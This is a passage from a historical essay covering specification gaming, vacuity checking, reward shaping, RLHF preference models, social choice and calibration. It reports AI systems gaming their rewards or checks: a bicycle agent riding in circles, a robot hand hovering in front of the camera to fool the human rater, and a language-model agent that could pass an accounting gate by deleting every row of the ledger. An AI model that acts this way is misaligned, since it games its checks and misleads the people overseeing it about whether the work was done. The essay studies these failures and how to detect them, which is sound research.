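Majumdar and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the remedy. Suppose robot 2 has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go on to the upper right. Robot 1, waiting in the lower middle cell, blocks its way, and neither can continue. The engineer hadn't known about the battery, so in the model robot 2 still had a way through.

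Cooperation is one of four goals that Bloem and colleagues set for synthesis. Another is that a controller should still do its best after an assumption fails, which $A \Rightarrow G$ does not require. If an air traffic system assumes at most 100 planes and a 101st arrives, the system can stop serving all of them and still satisfy the formula. Georgescu and colleagues were still working on this problem in 2026. Their arbiter example assumed that the connection would never be locked. When it was locked, an earlier repair method deleted that assumption, along with the guarantee that nobody gets access to a locked connection. Weakening the assumption from "always unlocked" to "always eventually unlocked" would have preserved every guarantee.

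### Vacuous passes

Hardware engineers had met the same loophole two decades earlier when checking existing designs. They used model checkers, programs that prove whether every run of a design satisfies a formula. The formula $\Box(r \to \Diamond g)$, for example, requires every request $r$ to be followed eventually by a grant $g$. If a wiring mistake keeps the request signal off, the design satisfies the formula because no request ever comes, so the engineer sees a pass and misses the mistake.

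In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an automatic test for vacuous passes. The test replaces part of the formula and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, $\Box(r \to \Diamond g)$ requires that every request is eventually granted. Replacing $\Diamond g$ with "false" gives $\Box(r \to \text{false})$, which holds only if there are no requests. If the design passes this too, the part about grants had no influence on the original verdict.

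If the design fails the altered formula, the model checker prints a run that violates it. That run must contain a request, and since the original formula holds, a grant follows. This gives the engineer an example of the design meeting the requirement by granting an actual request.

The IBM group reported that about 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. This is one group's summary of its own practice, but its members were professionals checking circuits that IBM meant to build.

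Their vacuity test would have flagged the blocking robot. The test replaces $G$ with "false", which gives $A \Rightarrow \text{false}$. This formula holds if $A$ fails on every run, so the blocking controller satisfies it and the cooperative one doesn't. Non-conflictingness is stricter. It also rules out a controller that makes robot 1 cooperate if robot 2 sets off promptly and block it otherwise. $A$ holds on at least one run of that controller, so the altered formula fails and the vacuity test doesn't flag it.

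### Bicycles, shaping and self-driving cars

Reinforcement learning researchers were finding loopholes in rewards at about the same time. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used shaping, the behavioural psychology technique of giving extra rewards for partial progress. The agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna started in 2018.

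Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses no points for moving away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points and ends where it began. If the goal is a kilometre away, 100 loops earn as many points as arriving, and the bicycle can keep looping to earn more.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

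$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring the discount, the 10 metres back now cost 10 points and a loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping reward not of this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it makes the wrong policy optimal.

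The theorem ensures that the designer's hints don't distort the original reward, but that reward may be wrong too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down instead.

Reward designers for self-driving cars were still making elementary mistakes two decades after the theorem on safe reward shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving, and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is whether any shaping is of the safe kind. Another is how often a car can crash before the reward function ranks driving below staying parked.

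Suppose a designer gives a car one point per kilometre and deducts 50 for a crash. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres then outscores one that stays parked, although human drivers go hundreds of thousands of kilometres between reported crashes. A designer can find this error with simple arithmetic before training anything. Knox and colleagues also objected to designing rewards by trial and error, because a reward adjusted until one learning program behaves well may fail with a better one.

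### DeepMind's definition and its sources

Majumdar and colleagues wrote that blocking controllers "satisfy the letter of the specification but not its intent". A year later, Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The two descriptions are interchangeable, but this is poor evidence that either group had read the other's work, because contrasting letter with intent is ordinary English and Krakovna had been using similar words since 2018.

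The examples are better evidence. The DeepMind article draws on robotics, video games and experiments with human feedback. An April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the oldest from the early 1980s. Most come from evolutionary computing, reinforcement learning and games, and none come from reactive synthesis or model checking.

Two entries come from software engineering. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by mutating it, had to fix a sorting routine so that its output was in order. It made the routine return an empty list. An empty list has no elements out of order, so this is vacuous satisfaction, though it isn't called that. The entry cites a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution. GenProg fell within the collectors' field because it searches by evolution. Synthesis tools don't, which may be the whole reason they are absent.

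Safety researchers absorbed the work on shaping. The list includes the bicycle and a soccer robot from the 1999 paper that learned to vibrate against the ball because touching it earned a reward. Krakovna and colleagues also state the theorem's condition, and Russell himself is an obvious route by which the work could have reached the field. But neither the list nor the article mentions the work on assumption-violating controllers, which would have been useful for one of the three open challenges that Krakovna and colleagues named. That challenge was to design agents that correct mistaken assumptions instead of gaming them, and Bloem and colleagues had compared a range of approaches to a similar problem six years earlier. Those approaches would not have solved it, because they work only for assumptions the engineer has written down, and Krakovna and colleagues were mostly worried about assumptions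 that never occurred to the designer.

The nearest counterpart in safety research is relative reachability, which Krakovna and others at DeepMind proposed in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, so the agent has a reason not to break a vase on the way to its goal. Non-conflictingness also keeps options open, but only those another party needs for its stated goals, and it forbids closing them instead of penalising the agent for it. Neither method is a special case of the other, so neither is a reinvention of the other.

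### Vacuous checks on AI agents

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) took the term "vacuity" from the IBM group's work and applied it to AI agents. In each of their 69 tasks, a language-model agent keeps working until a separate check, called a gate, accepts the result or the budget runs out. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts when the work is missing or empty.

One check on a set of accounts required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting everything in it. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check didn't test whether any were missing.

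Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a file of known law reports, so it missed citations to any report outside the file. It passed a made-up case because it detected no citations in the document.

To find such faults, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work and recorded which gates still accepted it. The program that did the damage had no access to the gates' code. They also had five AI agents create subtler damage, showing them each task's purpose but not its gate.

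The researchers counted 47 faults in code that had already passed review and shipped. They call all 47 vacuous, but by their own categories at most 34 can fit their definition. Twenty gates accepted damaged work, and 14 still did so after a partial repair. Of the other 13, two rejected good work and 11 reported a rejection as a malfunction of the gate itself.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave this result little weight because the same damage had guided the repairs. They then stopped changing the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage that kept the work's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with nothing beneath them or functions that do nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such pieces, or 23.3 per cent (95 per cent interval, 14 to 35 per cent).

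The raw count was 21 of 67, but seven of those pieces did meet their requirement. For example, emptying test code is one way to obey a rule that forbids fixed delays in it. Ten of the remaining 14 involved a rule about every item in a collection that was now empty. Three more came from gates that checked for headings but not for text under them. The team had already fixed that fault in a fourth gate but hadn't looked for it in the others.

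The 23.3 per cent figure applies to one team's gates and a type of damage chosen to get past them, so it doesn't measure how often real agents get away with bad work. The rise from zero is more informative because it came from changing the test and leaving the gates alone. Anyone who repairs a check until it passes a fixed set of tests can expect a similar rise when the tests change.

The method also differs from IBM's, despite the shared name. Beer and colleagues altered the formula but not the design, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the gate fixed and altered the work. The Bhardwaj paper is about the cost and reliability of agent software, so it is evidence that AI engineers, though not necessarily safety researchers, have adopted the concept of vacuity.

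### What formulas and learned rewards can each express

A formula can state requirements about an endless future. For example, $\Box\Diamond g$ requires $g$ to occur infinitely often. Developers can't learn this requirement by fitting a reward to people's choices between recorded clips, because every clip is finite. After any clip, $g$ may still occur infinitely often or never again, so no number of comparisons can show which the person wanted.

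Discounting can favor behavior that violates the specification, even if the designer writes the reward by hand. Suppose the formula requires a robot to keep returning to the goal forever, each step at the goal earns one point, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that stays at the goal for its first 100 steps and then leaves for good violates the formula but earns a discounted total of about 63 points. One that spends a single step in every 100 at the goal, forever, satisfies the formula but earns only about 1.6.

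Rewards calculated from runs fail to capture non-conflictingness for a different reason. Suppose that in training, robot 2 happens to move only between the upper left and upper middle cells. A blocker and a cooperative controller that both wait in the lower middle cell then produce identical runs, so any reward calculated from those runs gives them the same score. A formula about possible futures distinguishes them without anyone having to observe the difference.

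IBM's vacuity test removes parts of a formula to see what depends on them. A learned reward can't be tested this way because it is a network with millions or billions of weights, and no group of weights corresponds to a clause like "and then grants the request". Developers can still test the reward by feeding it empty or hollowed-out work.

A learned reward can capture qualities that people recognise but can't define. Krakovna and colleagues note that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Written rules for such qualities tend to be crude. One of the gates in *Bounded Loops* counts prose as readable if its sentences average 25 words or fewer, which Bhardwaj and colleagues admit is only a proxy. A learned reward can also rank two acceptable answers, while a formula in ordinary temporal logic simply accepts both. But a learned reward makes people's judgement part of the specification,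 and a system can exploit errors in that judgement. In one of DeepMind's examples, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person watching believe the hand had grasped it.

Developers can combine a written check with a model acting as judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring both to accept a piece of work can't let through more bad work than the written check alone. This holds however poor or easily fooled the judge is, because everything that passes both has passed the written check. A bad judge can only add wrongful rejections. If acceptance by either one were enough, an agent that persuaded the judge could bypass the written check.

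## Learning what people want from their choices

The model that turns people's comparisons into a learned reward dates to 1927, when the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as how extreme an opinion is. He had people compare items two at a time. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time, so people sometimes pick the item that is actually lower on the quality being measured, more often when the two are close. How often people choose each item therefore indicates how far apart the two are.

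### Fitting scores to comparisons

Thurstone described the varying impressions with the normal curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and is easier to calculate with. If option $i$ has score $r_i$, the chance that someone prefers it to option $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} .$$

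Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Bradley and Terry were themselves rediscovering a model that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published in 1929 for ranking tournament players.

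Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one condition for each option:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,P(i \succ j) = w_i ,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times people compared $i$ with $j$, and $w_i$ is the number of times they picked $i$. Each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins.

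Suppose people compare three replies in pairs, 100 times per pair. They prefer A to B 73 times, B to C 73 times, and A to C 80 times. The first two results suggest a gap of 1 between neighboring scores, which would predict 88 wins for A over C. The best-fitting scores are 0.82, 0 and −0.82, which predict 69, 69 and 84 wins. These scores match each reply's total wins, including A's 153, even though the prediction for every pair is wrong.

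### What behaviour reveals about a reward

People's actions are also evidence of what they want. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual question in control theory by asking which costs make a given feedback law optimal, a problem engineers call inverse optimal control. For a linear system with one control and a cost of the form $\int (x^\top Q x + u^2)\,dt$, an optimal law must satisfy $|1+L(\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency, the inequality that gives an LQR its stability margins. In the reactor example, where the optimal gain is $k = 1+\sqrt{1+q}$, an observer who sees a gain of 3 can infer that $q = 3$. A gain of 1.5 isn't optimal for any positive $q$.

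Allowing a wider choice of costs makes the question nearly trivial. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control. For example, $u = -kx$ minimises $\int (u+kx)^2\,dt$ because it makes the cost zero. Even $k = ½$, which lets the reactor overheat, is optimal for a cost of this form. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out when two different costs lead to the same law.

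Ng and Russell brought Kalman's question into Markov decision processes in 2000, according to the history in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The same difficulty arose there. If $R(s) = 0$ in every state, then $J_R(\pi) = 0$ for every policy $\pi$, so every policy is optimal and no amount of observed behaviour can rule this reward out. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addressed this by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

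People's mistakes make the problem easier. If someone takes better actions more often but not always, the frequencies indicate how much better those actions seem to her. A common model sets $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that even complete knowledge of such a policy leaves one free number for each state. For any function $v(s)$ whatever, the reward

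$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, with $v$ as its value function. Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions a reward has $nk$ numbers, but a policy has only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The terms in $v$ are a shaping reward of the safe kind, with potential $-v$.

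Suppose a woman goes to the gym on 73 per cent of evenings, so going is worth 1 more to her than resting. She may enjoy it (1 point today and nothing tomorrow), or she may dislike it (−0.8 today) but value feeling fit (2 points tomorrow, worth 1.8 today at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$). Her behaviour would be the same either way. If she came to care less about the future, so that $\gamma$ fell to 0.5, she would still go on 73 per cent of evenings if she enjoyed it, but on only 55 per cent if she went to feel fit. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to determine their reward up to a constant.

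Economists had already reached the same model in a different way. In 1987 John Rust modelled when a manager replaces worn bus engines, and assumed that the manager also responds to random factors the economist can't see. Under a standard assumption about these factors, the manager's choices follow the formula above. Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula in 2008 from the principle of maximum entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) pointed out the match and called for more exchange between the fields. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the two literatures began independently, so this was a reinvention, though by machine-learning researchers rather than the safety field.

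Economists care more about the missing numbers because they want to predict how people will respond to new conditions, such as a lower tax on cars. They usually assume values for these numbers. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that fixing the reward of a reference action in each state supplies exactly $n$ numbers. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred preferences are wrong too. For example, an economist who assumed that resting is worth zero whether or not a person is fit would conclude that the woman who hates the gym enjoys it.

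Safety researchers were drawing on this work by 2022. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) cite Rust and follow the econometricians Charles Manski and Elie Tamer in describing the whole set of rewards that fit the data, instead of adding assumptions until one is left. They were also the first to work out formally what comparisons between sequences of actions leave undetermined. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same policy. It can matter when a system moves to a new environment, because behaviour in the old one doesn't constrain the reward for transitions that were impossible there.

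### From a trainer's ratings to RLHF

People can't demonstrate tasks they can't perform, such as controlling a robot with an unfamiliar body, so roboticists tried asking people to judge a robot's behaviour instead. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person rates an agent's actions while watching it, and the system fits a model that predicts the ratings. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human feedback to train the controller of an artificial limb.

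Other groups asked for comparisons instead of ratings. From 2011 Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs of a robot. In 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues used pairs of short sequences, but they simulated the answers instead of asking people. Both groups assumed that the reward depended in a simple way on features that a programmer had chosen.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced those features with a neural network. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. The system fitted the network to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards. Meanwhile, an agent trained on the fitted reward and produced new clips for people to judge. The researchers allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.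 With that allowance, the predicted chance that a person picks a clip scoring 1 point higher is 71 per cent instead of 73, and the prediction never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the difference in scores.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task nobody had written a reward for. Collecting comparisons only at the start of training worked badly. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

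"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was safety work, coauthored by Amodei, and it drew openly on earlier research. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group and collect comparisons in a way that closely follows Wilson's. They also cite TAMER, Bradley and Terry, Ng and Russell, the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo's rating system for chess. They describe their main contribution as scaling up the earlier work.

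Christiano and colleagues don't cite Thurstone or Kalman, which matters little, since readers can trace both through the works they do cite. But they also cite nothing from econometrics on how to model people's choices, and nothing on voting. They knew that their raters disagreed but treated the disagreement as error, listing inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons why human labels sometimes did worse than simulated ones.

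In robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) published a method for learning driving preferences in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. It appeared a month after Christiano's preprint, so the two count as simultaneous. Their system generates each pair of trajectories so that the person's choice between them will eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. If every choice eliminated half of them, ten choices would leave about one in a thousand.

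In a follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 such questions about a simulated driving task and a second task. Most preferred similar driving, but two seemed to have different views on avoiding collisions and may have preferred a more aggressive style. This difference was visible because the study fitted a separate reward function to each person's answers. Pooling the answers would have produced a driving style somewhere in between.

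### People who differ

Pooling became standard between 2019 and 2022, when developers applied the method to language models. They collected comparisons from many contractors and fitted one reward to all the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular 2023 method, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that DPO pools people in the same way.

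Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer brief replies to detailed ones by a score difference of 3, and the other half prefer detailed replies by the same amount. The pooled choices split 50–50, so the fitted difference is zero, as it would be if no user had a preference. Asking each rater about two similar pairs would distinguish these cases. Indifferent raters would choose the same style both times 50 per cent of the time, while raters with strong preferences would do so 91 per cent of the time. The developer would have to record which rater gave each answer and use that information.

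Economists had dealt with this problem for decades. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a logit model for choices among any number of options. Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of this model. *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) explains that McFadden's model can represent tastes that vary systematically, for instance with income, but not tastes that vary at random between people. Its successor, mixed logit, averages the logit probabilities over a distribution of tastes. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a partly random utility.

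*MixDPO* (2026) brings mixed logit into preference training and credits McFadden. Behavioural economics had arrived slightly earlier, in 2024, when Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues trained language models with an objective based on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses unequally. Safety researchers ignored both lines of work in the first years of RLHF but have since begun to use them.

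### Combining conflicting preferences

Describing people's differences better doesn't settle what the model should do when they disagree. Social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences, started with Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved its best-known theorem, that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and letting no one person dictate the result.

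Suppose three raters rank three replies to the same question.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brief | detailed | cautious |
| 2 | detailed | cautious | brief |
| 3 | cautious | brief | detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief reply to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed reply to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious reply to the brief one. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever reply is chosen, a majority prefers another. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would on average if the raters had tossed coins. The fitted reward therefore indicates indifference even though the raters have a three-way conflict.

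The model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, but the actual split is two to one, so comparing predictions with the data pair by pair would still reveal the conflict. This is difficult in practice because developers rarely collect many judgements of the same two replies.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. If people compare every pair equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest fitted score, because an option's predicted wins rise with its score and must match its actual wins. Ranking options by total wins is Borda's rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Fitted to these rankings, the model predicts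 a 58 per cent preference for red over blue, when 60 per cent of the group prefer blue.

Suppose three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. Counting the pairwise comparisons each colour wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. The scores in a reward model can likewise depend on which other replies the developer included. They can also depend on whether people answer honestly. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like red least, blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the problems to expect in RLHF, along with dissatisfied majorities and the loss of rare but important minority preferences.

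### When safety researchers turned to voting theory

The link between Bradley–Terry and Borda was known before RLHF existed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits it to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues. *Jackpot!* and several other recent papers credit only the 2024 paper, which may have been a reinvention but has received most of the credit. The 2024 paper also went further, showing how the same averaging occurs when raters respond to circumstances that the model can't see.

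Interest in applying social choice to RLHF grew suddenly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) lists nine independent papers on the topic that appeared during its preparation, from September 2023 to May 2024. Research on RLHF therefore mostly ignored voting theory from 2017 until 2023 and has been drawing on it since. Several of the researchers had worked on voting before, so much of the growth came from people moving into RLHF.

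The delay probably did little harm at first, because people hardly disagree about what a backflip looks like. They disagree more about what a chatbot should say on politics or medicine. But the theorems don't show how often real raters' preferences conflict in these ways, or how much worse those conflicts make a deployed model.

Some of voting theory also doesn't carry over. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that an election chooses one winner from a fixed list, while a reward model has to score replies that nobody has rated. The rule that a majority's first choice must win has no clear equivalent for reward models. In the forum post *Alignment Gaps*, a researcher complained that alignment papers overlook social choice and older work on reasoning with preferences. A commenter replied that this can be like asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite one on mice.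 The commenter also doubted that many papers on learning values would benefit from a comparison with prospect theory, though Ethayarajh's method did.

Recent work has gone in two directions. Some researchers keep a single score for each reply but change how they fit it. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee that a reply scores higher than another if all raters prefer it, and that the scores follow the majority's choices if those choices form a consistent ranking across every pair. In the colour example, the majority's ranking is blue, red, green, so blue would come first.

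Scores always put options in an order, so no reweighting can make them represent a cycle. The same paper reports a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't be true in general for a short list of replies. If raters are equally likely to hold each of the six rankings of three replies, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent as raters are added. Cycles become likely when the number of possible replies is very large, as it is for a language model, but only if people's tastes are varied enough.

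Other researchers do not use a single score. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, in which the model learns a policy whose replies people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. This matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984 and that *Jackpot!* recommends for alignment. This rule picks blue every time in the colour example, and each of the three replies a third of the time in the cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size, so the model would answer blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent in the colour example.

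Rawat also lists a method that protects the worst-off group, and personalisation, which avoids voting. A system that knew the three raters could give each of them their favourite reply. That works for length and tone, but not when people disagree about what the system should do for somebody else, such as whether to explain to a stranger how to pick a lock.

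## Calibration: confidence that matches how often one is right

A reward fitted to people's choices indicates which answer they preferred, but not how likely that answer is to be right or whether the system's stated confidence in it deserves trust. Weather forecasters faced this problem first, because they state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened.

### Calibration, accuracy and honesty

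A weather forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often it rains. The statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 definition requires them to match at every probability she uses, not only on average.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 15 per cent on 80 of the days, and it rains on 12 of them. She says 90 per cent on the other 20, and it rains on 18. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts are useful. A third forecaster sorts the days in the same way but says 0 and 100 per cent instead of 15 and 90, so she is overconfident.

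Accuracy is how often someone's best guess is right. The discerning and overconfident forecasters both guess right on 86 days, so they are equally accurate, but only the discerning one is calibrated.

Calibration is different from honesty, which means stating what one believes. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who knows tomorrow's weather but always gives a 30 per cent chance of rain is calibrated, even though she is being dishonest. A forecaster who sincerely believes her guesses are infallible is honest, but her confidence is badly calibrated.

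### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed penalising each forecast by its squared error, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $p$ and states $q$, she expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2-2pq+p \;=\; (q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

In a forecaster's expected Brier score, only the term $(q-p)^2$ depends on $q$, the probability she states, and it is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, the probability she believes. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she believes. The plain distance $|q-y|$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is not a proper penalty, because someone who believed in a 30 per cent chance of rain would do best by stating zero.

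The same algebra splits a forecaster's record into two parts. If she gives the forecast $q_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ days, and it rains on a fraction $o_k$ of them, her average penalty is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1-o_k)}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

The refinement term is small if she separates wet days from dry ones, whatever numbers she attaches to them. Lower is better throughout.

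| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 15% or 90% | 86% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Says 0% or 100% on the same days | 86% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better than the perfectly calibrated one who always says 30 per cent. Ranking them by the calibration term alone would reverse the order.

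### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. Unlike the forecaster who always says 30 per cent, she doesn't even need to know how often it rains.

The forecaster needs the randomness. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50 per cent.

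A simplified version of the method works from her past errors. Suppose she rounds her forecasts to tenths. Across the days when she said 40 per cent, it has rained six more times than she predicted, and across the days when she said 50 per cent, six fewer. Today she tosses a coin to choose between 40 and 50. If it rains, either the surplus at 40 grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50 shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry, either the surplus shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5. Either way, her total error grows by 0.05 on average, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the weather. She can make this growth as small as she likes by rounding to a finer scale.

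Good calibration alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge. Assessing knowledge also requires a measure of refinement, or a score such as Brier's that combines calibration and refinement.

### Chow's rule for declining to answer

Sometimes it is better to give no answer. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful one to a clerk. Let a misreading cost $C_e$, a rejection cost $C_r$ and a correct reading cost nothing. If the machine's best guess is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average, so the machine should answer only if

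$$p > 1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If referring a pattern to a clerk costs 1 and misreading it costs 10, the machine should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection* gives the usual rule, which is to reject a pattern if every possible class has a probability below $1-t$, where $t$ is the cost of rejection divided by the cost of an error, $C_r/C_e$.

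Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), where he showed that one can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rate. Let $R(t)$ be the share of cases that the machine rejects at threshold $t$. A case on the borderline has a chance $t$ of being wrong, so rejecting a further 1 per cent of cases at that point removes errors equal to $t$ per cent of cases. Adding up these steps gives the error rate:

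$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s).$$

Suppose the machine's best guesses have risks of error spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. If it answers everything, it gets 25 per cent of cases wrong. If it rejects the half with risks above 25 per cent, wrong answers fall to 6.25 per cent of all cases. These rates can be calculated without checking any answers, but they are correct only if the machine's probabilities are calibrated. An overconfident machine rejects too few cases, and its calculated error rate is too low.

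Researchers applied the idea to neural networks early. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) compared two ways for a network at the US standards institute to reject hand-printed characters, including a simple threshold on the activation of the winning output neuron.

### Penalising wrong answers in AI benchmarks

Language models often give confident, plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blamed this partly on how developers grade the models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A model that always guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

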